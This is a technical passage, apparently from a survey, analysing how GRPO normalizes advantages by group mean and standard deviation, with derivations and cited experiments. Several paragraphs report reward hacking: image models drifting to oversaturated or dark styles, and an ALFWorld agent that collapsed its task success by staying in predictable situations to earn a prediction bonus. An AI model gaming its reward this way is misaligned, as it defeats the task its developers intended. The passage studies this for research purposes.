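Suppose seven responses have a reward of 2.0 and the eighth has 2.1. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, and would get the same advantage if its reward were 100. If the rewards were only mean-centred, those advantages would be 0.09 and 86. The limit on the advantage stops a single corrupted reward from dominating a batch, but it also makes the advantage a poor measure of how good an exceptional response is. Even a trivial lead gets the maximum advantage if the other responses are tied.

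### When the differences are only noise

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the population standard deviation turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Without the division, the best response would get 0.5 in the first group and 0.05 in the second.

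Treating prompts equally is a mistake if the small differences in reward come from errors in the reward model. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.04 on every prompt. On half of the prompts, the true quality of responses varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, and on the other half, all responses are equally good. Noise then accounts for about 2 per cent of the sum of squared mean-centred advantages. Standardizing gives the advantages on every prompt the same spread, which raises the noise share to about half.

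Evaluator noise can be large enough to change the sign of a response's advantage. Weng and colleagues score open-ended responses with a language model that applies a rubric and also gives an overall grade. They took 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and scored every response ten times. The sign of a response's advantage flipped 18.6 per cent of the time. Adding programs that check explicit requirements, such as length limits, reduced this to 11.8 per cent. They had selected prompts whose responses differed in meeting such requirements, so the programs may help less on other prompts.

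If the errors are independent each time, their contributions cancel over many groups, and the main effect is slower training. But a systematic error, such as a reward model's slight preference for long answers, pushes in the same direction in every group. Standardizing gives this preference full weight wherever nothing else separates the responses. Larger groups don't help, because they just estimate the same small spread more accurately.

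### Three tests of the problem

Weng and colleagues replaced the division by s with a fixed multiplier of 6, which gives the best response a value of 3 in the widely spread group above and 0.3 in the close one. In their comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the two versions began similarly, but the one with the fixed multiplier then improved faster and peaked higher on both the training reward and a test of instruction following. This is only weak evidence for dropping the division for graded rewards, because they describe the comparison as a diagnostic experiment and it used a different evaluator from their main runs.

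In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame dividing by the group's spread for reward hacking in image generation, where reward scores rise while image quality falls. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight. With the reward model HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160, and with UnifiedReward they drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. Both reward models give similar images nearly identical scores, so the spread is small and dividing by it produces large advantages, which Wang and colleagues call an "illusory advantage". Hacking began earlier with HPSv2, whose scores were closer together.

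Their remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats. As a control, they computed win rates from the same UnifiedReward scores. The dark drift largely disappeared, and the result on their test of how well images match prompts rose from 63.6 to 64.3. Using win rates from a separate model that compares images in pairs raised it to 69.5, so most of the improvement came from the pairwise model.

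The control doesn't isolate the effect of a small divisor, because Wang and colleagues still divide the win rates by their standard deviation. Without ties, the win rates computed from eight scores are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the best image gets a standardized advantage of 1.53 even if its lead is negligible. Using win rates does reduce the advantage of an image with an outlying score, which could reach 2.65 with raw scores. The experiment favours ranks over raw scores for these reward models. Testing the proposed cause would require training on the original scores without the division, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

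In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) removed only the division. Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At every step, it also predicted features of what it would observe next, and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1 per episode, one hundredth of the reward for success.

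In a group where every attempt fails, however, the main reward is the same for all. Let sᵢ be the total change in prediction accuracy in attempt i, and λ the coefficient, here 0.1. If other differences are negligible, the standardized advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient cancels, so making the extra reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect. The software standardized individual steps rather than whole attempts. With four attempts of up to 50 steps each, it could pool as many as 200 values, which raises the maximum size of an advantage from 1.5 to about 14. Wang measured advantages with absolute values of 7 to 9.

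With the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell to about 1 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for training without the prediction reward. The agents learned to predict perfectly by staying in situations where nothing surprising happened. Cutting the coefficient to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference. Removing only the division raised the success rate to 51.6 per cent, and discarding the groups in which every attempt failed raised it to 39.6 per cent.

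Training also collapsed with groups of 8 and 16, so sampling error from small groups was not the cause. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4 per cent but training didn't collapse. Amplified noise therefore reduced success, but collapse required a reward that the agent could raise without doing the task. The baseline runs included a small penalty for invalid actions, which the division amplified in the same way, and remained stable, so a small reward that is compatible with the task can be amplified safely.

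### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by σ as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. For pass-or-fail rewards, they model the policy as a simple function of fixed features and prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p, as a function of the model's parameters, is at most proportional to the reward variance p(1 − p). When curvature is high, the gradient changes quickly, so a long step can overshoot. Longer steps are therefore safe on prompts with low variance, and dividing by σ makes the steps on those prompts longer.

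If the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, meaning that an update for one prompt doesn't affect another, the paper's bound on convergence is tighter with the division whenever σ, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A success rate of 20 or 80 per cent gives a σ of 0.4. A tighter bound doesn't prove that training is faster. The theory also assumes exact gradients and known variances, so it leaves out the sampling error in s. The gradients measured in the paper were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but less so later.

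Ge and colleagues then tested three versions with groups of eight. All three subtract the group mean and differ only in the divisor. The table shows final accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and average accuracy late in training for a 7-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Divisor | 1.5B, harder GSM8K problems | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
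| Group's standard deviation | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
| Whole batch's standard deviation | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| None | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation helped the smaller model, mainly after the first 100 steps, when success rates on different prompts had spread out. It made no measurable difference to the larger model, which could solve 68 per cent of its training problems at the start. In a single run of the larger model on harder problems, the version with division scored about 6 points higher on a competition test. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* stated in its 2025 abstract that normalization "consistently improves stability and convergence", a stronger claim than these later results support.

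Dividing by s has limited influence here because pass-or-fail groups can't have an arbitrarily small non-zero spread. In a mixed group of eight, s lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. Dividing by the true σ would scale up a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate five times as much as an evenly split prompt. Small groups therefore reduce both the benefit that the theory predicts and the harm that near-ties cause with continuous rewards.

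Whether to divide by s depends on why the rewards in a group are close together. With a reliable verifier, s is small because one outcome is rare, and the difference between a pass and a fail is real, so Ge and colleagues are right that dividing can help. With a reward model, s may be small because the responses are equally good, and dividing then magnifies the reward model's errors. The critics' objection holds in that case, especially when the model being trained can exploit those errors.

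Dividing by the group's spread can still make sense with a reward model if its whole scale varies between prompts. If both the real differences and the errors are ten times smaller on one prompt, rescaling loses nothing. Developers can check whether division is amplifying noise by scoring the same responses several times. If repeated scores of one response vary about as much as the scores of different responses, it is mostly amplifying noise. Repeated scoring can't reveal a consistent preference for dark images or predictable situations, which requires a separate measure of quality.

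## What a finite group optimizes on average

To find out whether the sampling errors of small groups cancel over many steps, average the update over all the groups that the current model might write for one prompt. Let v_i = ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x) be the direction that makes response y_i more likely. The group's contribution to the step is then

$$\hat u=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,v_i$$

This describes a step on freshly sampled responses. It leaves out clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move the policy when it reuses the same responses for several steps.

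### Subtracting the mean

Let b_i be the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses, the baseline of the leave-one-out method. The rewards of the whole group add up to R_i + (G − 1)b_i, so

$$R_i-\bar R=R_i-\frac{R_i+(G-1)\,b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

Since the model writes its responses independently, b_i is independent of v_i, whose average is zero. The product b_i v_i therefore averages to zero as well, and only the reward term remains:

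$$\mathbb{E}[\hat u^{\mathrm{centred}}]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$$

The factor (G − 1)/G is the same for every prompt, so the average step over a batch points in the right direction at any group size. The proof requires each reward to depend only on its own response, so it doesn't cover, for example, a bonus for differing from the rest of the group.

With pass-or-fail rewards, unanimous groups, in which every sample passes or every sample fails, contribute nothing. This doesn't bias the mean-centred update, because the mixed groups make up for it exactly, but it does make the update noisier. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a prompt with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and groups of 128. About 98.7 per cent of the groups are unanimous, and the variance of the update is at least 77.6 times the squared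 length of its average. They derive the bound for GRPO, but the argument applies to any method in which unanimous groups contribute nothing.

### Dividing pass-or-fail rewards by the spread

Suppose that k of the G responses pass, with k neither 0 nor G. The group's standard deviation is s = √(k(G − k))/G, and the standardized advantages are

$$A_{\mathrm{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\mathrm{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

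With one pass in a group of eight, these are 2.65 and −0.38. Now add up the contributions. The k passes have a total advantage of √(k(G − k)), and the fails have the same total with a minus sign. Dividing by G gives the result that Bay and Yearick call the group-standard-deviation identity:

$$\hat u=s\,(\bar v_{\mathrm{pass}}-\bar v_{\mathrm{fail}})$$

where the bars denote averages over the passing and the failing responses. The same steps without the division give s² in place of s. In a group of eight, the standardized update multiplies the contrast between passes and fails by 0.33 if one response passes and by 0.5 if four do. The mean-centred update multiplies it by 0.11 and 0.25.

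Bay and Yearick conclude that the standard deviation is the size of the learning signal. That is true of the coefficient, but the contrast has a length of its own, which also depends on the prompt. To find its average, write the gradient of the success rate as ∇p = E[R v]. Only passing responses contribute to this average, so the mean of v among them is ∇p/p, and by the same reasoning it is −∇p/(1 − p) among failing ones. The contrast therefore averages ∇p/(p(1 − p)) whatever the value of k, and it is longest on very hard and very easy prompts if ∇p is equally long on all of them. The average update is

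$$\mathbb{E}[\hat u]=w_G(p)\,\nabla_\theta p,\qquad w_G(p)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{p(1-p)},\qquad \mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

Bay and Yearick calculate this average for a model with a single parameter per prompt, and Kim and Barke prove the corresponding result for any policy. Division therefore preserves the direction of the average update on a single prompt, but it changes how much each prompt counts in the combined step because w_G depends on p.

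### The arcsine objective

As G grows, s approaches √(p(1 − p)) and the weight becomes

$$w_\infty(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p$$

With pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the model's pass rate on a prompt, while plain policy gradients maximize the average of p. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Davis and Recht.

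Raising a prompt's success rate from 1 to 5 per cent adds 0.25 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 50 to 54 per cent adds only 0.08, though the average success rate rises by the same amount in both cases. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same objective using the population mean and standard deviation, so the objective doesn't come from sampling error and larger groups can't remove it.

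Yao and colleagues also point out that subtracting the KL penalty from each reward before standardizing changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so the update no longer follows the arcsine objective minus a KL term. They instead add the penalty after computing the advantages.

### Small groups weaken the effect

For finite G, the average of s is below √(p(1 − p)), because the standard deviation is a concave function of the share of passes. A Taylor expansion around p gives Bay and Yearick's approximation:

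$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\approx 1-\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}$$

According to the exact sum, a group of eight responses produces, on average, 93 per cent of the large-group update for a prompt with a success rate of one half and 54 per cent for a prompt with a success rate of 5 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent of the large-group update takes 11 responses on the first prompt and 69 on the second. The approximation is poor where unanimous groups are common. For a group of eight on the second prompt, it gives 67 per cent instead of 54.

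The shortfall affects every prompt. The average of s² is (1 − 1/G)p(1 − p), and the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so the ratio of the average s to √(p(1 − p)) is at most √(1 − 1/G), a bound that Okonkwo and colleagues prove. For G = 8 this is 0.935. A higher learning rate can make up for a shortfall common to all prompts, but not for the difference between a prompt at 93 per cent and one at 54 per cent.

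That difference counteracts the arcsine effect. The table shows w_G(p) relative to its value at p = 0.5, calculated from the exact sum. Prompts with success rates p and 1 − p have the same weight. Without the division, every entry would be 1.

| Success rate p | G = 2 or 3 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | Infinite group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
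| 0.05 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.93 | 5.03 |

In groups of two or three, all groups with both successes and failures have the same standard deviation of rewards, so dividing by it only changes the step length, and GRPO maximizes the average success rate. With eight responses, GRPO gives a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate 1.4 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent success rate, compared with five times in the large-group limit. As the success rate p approaches 0 or 1, the weight w_G(p) for a group of G responses approaches √(G − 1), while the large-group weight grows without bound.

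Because w_G depends only on p, integrating it gives an exact objective for every group size, as Okonkwo and colleagues note. The objective is linear in p for groups of two and three, and approaches the arcsine curve as G grows.

Whether the shortfall is a loss depends on the goal. Bay and Yearick take the large-group update as the target and conclude that a uniform group size gives hard prompts too few samples. For a developer who wants the highest average success rate, the shortfall is a partial correction, because it brings the weights of hard and ordinary prompts closer together. Larger groups would reduce the noise for that developer but also strengthen the reweighting.

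Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the reweighting from the solve rates in Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. With infinite groups, problems with solve rates below 10 or above 90 per cent would receive 24.7 per cent of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9 per cent under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation added less than 3 percentage points in the simulation, compared with about 11 for infinite groups.

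In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. Some of GRPO's lead may come from larger updates, because s never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not affect another.

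Prompts in a language model share parameters, so reweighting them changes the direction of the combined step. For groups of 16, Kim and Barke calculate weights of 3.16 at a success rate of 5 per cent and 1.87 at 50 per cent. (They use the sample standard deviation, which makes both weights slightly smaller but leaves their ratio unchanged.) If the gradients of the two success rates are equally long and at right angles, these weights turn the step about 14 degrees toward the harder prompt. The turn would be 21 degrees with infinitely large groups and zero with groups of two.

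With a KL penalty, the weight matters even on a single prompt, because it multiplies the reward part of the update but not the penalty. Relative to the reward, a KL coefficient of β acts like 0.32β on the harder prompt in this example and 0.53β on the other, so the model can move further from the reference policy on the harder prompt. Kim and Barke simulated the general effect by weakening the penalty relative to the reward and training with exact gradients. The original objective, with its full penalty, peaked at around step 70 and then fell, although the model ended with a higher expected reward.

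### Graded rewards and the loss for outliers

With three or more reward levels, division can also change the direction of the average update on a single prompt. Kim and Barke show that this update equals the ordinary policy gradient for a modified reward, which is a response's advantage averaged over all possible groupmates. The update's direction therefore depends on how this average advantage varies with the response's own reward.

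Their paper doesn't work out that dependence for graded rewards, but a Taylor expansion gives the leading correction. Let z = (R − μ)/σ be the response's population advantage. Write m for the group mean measured in the same way, and 1 + δ for s²/σ², where s is the population formula's standard deviation. The standardized advantage is then

$$\frac{z-m}{\sqrt{1+\delta}}\approx(z-m)\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}+\frac{3\delta^2}{8}\right)$$

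The response being scored is a member of its own group, so it shifts both statistics. Let γ and κ be the population averages of z³ and z⁴. With the response fixed and its groupmates random, the averages to order 1/G are

$$\mathbb{E}[m]=\frac{z}{G},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta]=\frac{z^2-2}{G},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\frac{\kappa-1}{G},\qquad \mathbb{E}[m\delta]=\frac{\gamma}{G}$$

Putting these into the expansion and collecting terms gives

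$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid z]\approx z+\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{3(\kappa-1)}{8}\,z-\frac{z^3}{2}\right)$$

The constant γ/2 is the same for every response to the prompt, so it has no effect on the average update. The linear term only changes the step length. The cubic term changes the direction, because it subtracts about z³/(2G) from each response's advantage, an amount that grows much faster than z. A very good or very bad response raises the group's standard deviation, and its distance from the mean reward is divided by that standard deviation. Training therefore reinforces very good responses and discourages very bad ones less than their rewards warrant.

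Pass-or-fail rewards provide a check on the formula. They take only two values, and any function of two values is a straight line, so the cubic term can't change the direction. Substituting z = √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and z = −√(p/(1 − p)) for a fail, together with the matching κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, makes the gap between pass and fail

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\left(1-\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}\right)$$

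which is the arcsine weight with exactly Bay and Yearick's shortfall.

When rewards are normally distributed and a response is three standard deviations above the mean, the formula predicts an average advantage of 2.65 in a group of 32, close to the 2.68 found by numerical integration. In a group of eight, it predicts 1.59, which is too low, since integration gives 2.02. The expansion requires z² to be small compared with G, but here z² is 9 and G is 8.

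The distortion in the group of eight is still large. A response one standard deviation above the mean has an average advantage of 1.01, almost exactly its population value, so the response at three standard deviations counts twice as much instead of three times as much. If one strategy for a prompt gives steady, moderately good results and another occasionally gives outstanding ones, the average update favours the steady strategy more than expected reward would justify.

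### Updates that follow no objective

With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO has an exact objective at every group size. With graded rewards it generally has none, even if the groups are infinitely large. The large-group update for a prompt is ∇μ/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose that the model's parameters go round a loop in four stages:

1. The mean reward rises while the spread is narrow.
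2. The spread widens at a constant mean.
3. The mean falls back while the spread is wide.
4. The spread narrows again at a constant mean.

The model is now back where it started, so any objective would have its original value. But the update weights each unit of mean reward by 1/σ, so the rise in the first stage counts for more than the equal fall in the third, and the total is positive. The update therefore cannot be the gradient of any function of the parameters. This loop cannot occur with pass-or-fail rewards, because p determines both the mean and the spread. The mean-centred update always follows the gradient of μ, so it avoids the problem for any rewards.

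*SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a different normalization. The method gives each of the M responses in a group a share w_i proportional to exp(R_i/τ), where τ is a temperature, and uses M·w_i − 1 as that response's advantage. For bounded rewards and very large groups, it maximizes the logarithm of the average of exp(R/τ). For pass-or-fail rewards it has an exact objective at any group size, but a counterexample in the paper shows that it need not have one when groups are finite and rewards are graded.

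The counterexample uses groups of two and three reward levels for which exp(R/τ) equals 1, 2 and 4. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of these levels. The average share of a response at level k, multiplied by two, is

$$m_k=2\sum_{\ell=1}^{3}p_\ell\,\frac{t_k}{t_k+t_\ell},\qquad (t_1,t_2,t_3)=(1,2,4)$$

Since the probabilities sum to one, raising p₁ with p₂ fixed means lowering p₃. An objective F(p₁, p₂) would therefore need a slope of m₁ − m₃ in p₁ and m₂ − m₃ in p₂. Working these out gives

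$$m_1-m_3=-\frac{p_2}{15}-\frac{3}{5},\qquad m_2-m_3=\frac{p_1}{15}-\frac{1}{3}$$

The two mixed second derivatives of any smooth function are equal. Here the first slope changes by −1/15 per unit of p₂ and the second by +1/15 per unit of p₁, so F can't exist.

Hernandez and colleagues don't apply the test to GRPO, but doing so is quick for groups of two. The better response gets an advantage of +1, the worse one gets −1, and tied responses get 0. A level's average advantage is the probability that the other response scores lower minus the probability that it scores higher, which gives m₁ − m₃ = −1 − p₂ and m₂ − m₃ = p₁ − 1. The mixed derivatives are −1 and +1, so GRPO fails the test as well. Each step of this version raises the model's chance of beating a response sampled from the model as it was before that step, so the basis for comparison changes as the model does.

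Without an objective, there is no single quantity that every small average step increases, but training can still improve a model. Hernandez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a graded reward based on the similarity of the response to a reference answer. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the score rose from 23.0 per cent to 71.0 with the softmax version and 64.0 with GRPO. In the large-group limit, GRPO's average update on a single prompt still points along ∇μ, so a small step along it raises that prompt's expected reward.

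They motivate their method partly by claiming that GRPO's weight diverges on easy prompts, but this is true only of the infinite-group formula. With eight responses, the weight rises from 1.86 at a success rate of one half to at most 2.65 as the success rate approaches 1. They also measured how the gradient was distributed across prompts during training on GSM8K. Prompts with success rates of at least 90 per cent accounted for 36 per cent of the gradient with GRPO and 10 per cent with the softmax version, which fits their claim. But prompts with success rates between 70 and 90 per cent accounted for 15 per cent with GRPO and 37 per cent with the softmax version, so the measurement is weak evidence of a smooth shift away from easy prompts.

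### The price of estimating the mean

Subtracting the group mean preserves the direction of the average update, but an estimated baseline makes single updates noisier than a known one would. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* calculates how much noisier by rewriting the leave-one-out update as an average over all pairs of responses:

$$\hat u^{\mathrm{LOO}}=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{2}\,(v_i-v_j)(R_i-R_j)$$

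An average of this kind, over all subsets of a fixed size, is a U-statistic, a class of estimators that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. Hoeffding's decomposition splits the update into three uncorrelated parts. One part is the true gradient, and another is the error that would remain if the developers knew μ and used it as the baseline. The last is the extra error from estimating μ. For bounded rewards, the mean squared error is therefore

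$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat u^{\mathrm{LOO}}-\nabla\mu\|^2=\frac{C}{G}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{G^2}\right)$$

where C/G is the error with the true mean as baseline. The group mean thus does as well as the true mean in the limit of large groups, which the paper calls the oracle property.

Estimating the baseline adds (σ²E‖v‖² + ‖∇μ‖²)/(G(G − 1)) to the squared error. If the squared length of v is unrelated to the squared advantage, and single responses' directions are much longer than the average gradient, this is about 1/(G − 1) of the squared error with a known mean. The squared error then doubles in groups of two, and rises by 14 per cent in groups of eight and by less than 2 per cent in groups of 64.

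The paper's experiment fits these figures. It measured gradient errors for versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 arithmetic questions. With eight responses per question, the error was close to the error with the true mean as the baseline, and with 32 or 64 responses the two were almost indistinguishable. Using no baseline gave a larger error at every group size from 4 to 64.

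The paper also proves that, asymptotically, no baseline that depends only on the prompt has a smaller error than the group mean. The proof assumes that the squared length of v is uncorrelated with the reward. This assumption may fail when correct and incorrect responses differ in length, since v is a sum over the tokens of the response. In that case the best baseline gives more weight to the rewards of responses for which v is long.

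The results about the trained policy need stronger assumptions. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward. A model that almost never solves its prompts comes close to violating this condition. With one prompt and one parameter, the log-odds of success, the gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. As p approaches 0, the gradient also approaches 0, while the gap approaches 1. The paper's asymptotic result excludes this limit by restricting the parameters to a bounded region, but the fixed multiple may then be tiny.

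With these and further assumptions, including step sizes that shrink in proportion to the inverse of the step number, the paper derives the limiting distribution of the policy's remaining shortfall in reward. As G grows, this distribution approaches the one for training with the true mean. (The same analysis yields an optimal group size for a fixed sampling budget.)

These optimality results all apply to the leave-one-out update without division by the standard deviation, so they describe RLOO and Dr. GRPO more closely than standard GRPO. A supplement extends to standardized rewards both the analysis of the gradient's error and the proof that the parameters converge to an optimal set. But the oracle result can't carry over unchanged if the target is the gradient of expected reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, for example, the standardized update on each prompt approaches ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) rather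 than ∇p as the group grows.

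## Bias among groups with mixed outcomes

Subtracting the group mean leaves the average update pointing in the right direction. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, nevertheless argue that small groups teach a model too little about hard prompts. Their argument has four steps:

1. If all responses in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero, so only mixed groups produce an update.
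2. On a hard prompt, with a success rate p below one half, unanimous failures are more common than unanimous passes. Leaving out both kinds removes more low group means than high ones, so the average mean of the remaining groups is above p.
3. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, so a mean that is too high makes the advantage too low.
4. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit. On easy prompts everything is reversed, and wrong answers get too little penalty.

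The claim about group means is correct, and its size is easy to calculate. Whether it makes the update biased is a separate matter.

### The mean of a mixed group

Let K be the number of passes in a group of G independent responses. Over all groups, K/G averages p. Groups in which everything fails add nothing to that average, and groups in which everything passes add p^G, so the mixed groups supply the remaining p − p^G. Dividing by the probability of a mixed group gives

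$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{G}\,\middle|\,\text{mixed}\right]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 0.1/0.57 = 0.176. The average error in the advantage is p minus this value, or −0.076. Subtracting p from the formula shows when the group mean is too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{G}\,\middle|\,\text{mixed}\right]-p=\frac{p(1-p)\left[(1-p)^{G-1}-p^{G-1}\right]}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

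For every group size of two or more, the bracket is positive when p is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. Yang and colleagues proved this for mean-centred advantages with pass-or-fail rewards.

| Success rate p | Average mean of mixed groups, G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.089 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.123 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.278 | 0.253 |
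| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A mixed group contains at least one pass, so its mean is at least 1/G. When p is below 1/G, the mean of every mixed group is therefore too high. With eight responses, this applies to all prompts with success rates below 12.5 per cent. For success rates spread evenly between 0 and 25 per cent, Yang and colleagues calculate a 78 per cent chance that the mean of a mixed group of eight is above the true rate.

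The result doesn't hold for graded rewards in general. An earlier version of the paper described the estimator as "systematically biased in an analogous manner" for continuous rewards, too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. In the current version, from November 2026, the size and direction of the error depend on the reward distribution and on the rule that decides which groups count. For example, when rewards are normally distributed, a group's mean is independent of its spread, so discarding groups with a small spread causes no error. The current abstract also limits the bias to "non-degenerate groups", meaning mixed ones, whereas the earlier version's conclusion described it as a fundamental limitation of group-relative algorithms.

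### Which answers the error affects

The error of −0.076 is an average over all responses in mixed groups, right and wrong together. The table separates them for p = 0.1 and G = 8:

| Mean-centred advantage | Population value | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Wrong answer | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.168 |

Correct answers get only (G − 1)/G = 7/8 of their population value because each response is counted in its own group mean. A slightly higher learning rate cancels this shortfall. The restriction to mixed groups isn't the cause. A group with a correct answer can't be a unanimous failure, so the restriction removes only the cases in which the other seven responses also pass, which happens once in ten million groups.

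The restriction to mixed groups affects the wrong answers, which get a penalty of 0.168 instead of 0.100. The leave-one-out advantage has the same average error of −0.076 in mixed groups, but correct answers get the right value, 0.900, and all of the error is on the wrong answers. The theorem's negative error on hard prompts therefore doesn't imply that correct answers get too little credit.

### From the advantage to the update

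Over all groups, the mean-centred update averages (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the success rate. The current version of the paper likewise states that the error in the advantage is zero when averaged over all groups. Unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update, so the mixed ones must supply all of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat u\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\Pr[\text{mixed}]}$$

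Even among mixed groups alone, the average update on a prompt has the right direction. In the example, it is 1.54 times as long as the true gradient, although the advantages are too low on average, because 17.6 per cent of the answers in mixed groups are correct, compared with 10 per cent overall. Selecting mixed groups raises both the group mean and the number of correct answers, but Yang and colleagues consider only the higher mean in their argument.

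What happens to the combined step depends on how the software treats unanimous groups:

- **It skips them.** If it still divides by the full number of prompts, nothing changes, because it has left out only zeros. If it divides by the number of mixed groups, it multiplies every contribution in the batch by the same number, which makes the step longer but doesn't turn it.
- **It replaces them with other prompts,** as *DAPO* does. Suppose that half of the prompts have a success rate of 10 per cent and half have 50. With groups of eight, 57 per cent of groups on the harder prompts are mixed, against 99 per cent on the others, so the harder prompts make up only 36 per cent of the groups that remain. But each of these groups contributes 1.54 times its prompt's gradient, compared with 0.88 times for the others. Multiplying share by contribution gives 0.56 in both cases, so the two kinds of prompt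 keep equal weight.
- **It redraws responses to the same prompt until the group is mixed.** Every prompt then supplies the same number of mixed groups, and nothing offsets the longer updates. The prompts at 10 per cent get 1.7 times the weight of those at 50 per cent, and a prompt at 1 per cent would get 13 times the weight.

Only redrawing biases the combined step, and it favours hard prompts. Correcting this bias would mean giving hard prompts less weight, whereas Yang and colleagues propose giving them more. They did not filter groups in their training runs, even when using *DAPO*'s algorithm, so the unanimous groups stayed in the batches and contributed zeros.

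### The result with division

Those runs divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the theorem about mean-centred advantages doesn't directly apply to them. Yang and colleagues prove separately that, in mixed groups, a correct answer's standardized advantage is on average below its population value of √((1 − p)/p) when p is below one half, and above it when p exceeds (G − 1)/G. The bias changes sign somewhere above one half, so correct answers to moderately easy prompts can also get too small an advantage.

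In groups with mixed outcomes, the shortfall does depend on the prompt's difficulty. With eight responses, a correct answer's normalized reward averages 2.09 instead of 3.00 at a success rate of 10 per cent, and 0.94 instead of 1.00 at 50 per cent. The shortfall comes from dividing by a standard deviation estimated from eight responses, and excluding unanimous groups again contributes almost nothing at the lower rate. The same shortfall keeps small groups from giving hard prompts the full arcsine weighting.

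This is a bias against hard prompts only if the target is the weighting that infinitely large groups would give. With eight responses, standard GRPO still gives a prompt with a 10 per cent success rate 1.25 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent success rate.

### The proposed correction

Yang and colleagues call their remedy History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate over recent batches, the *difficulty anchor*, and classifies each prompt as hard or easy relative to it. It then multiplies every advantage by

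$$\Phi=\lambda\,e^{D M}$$

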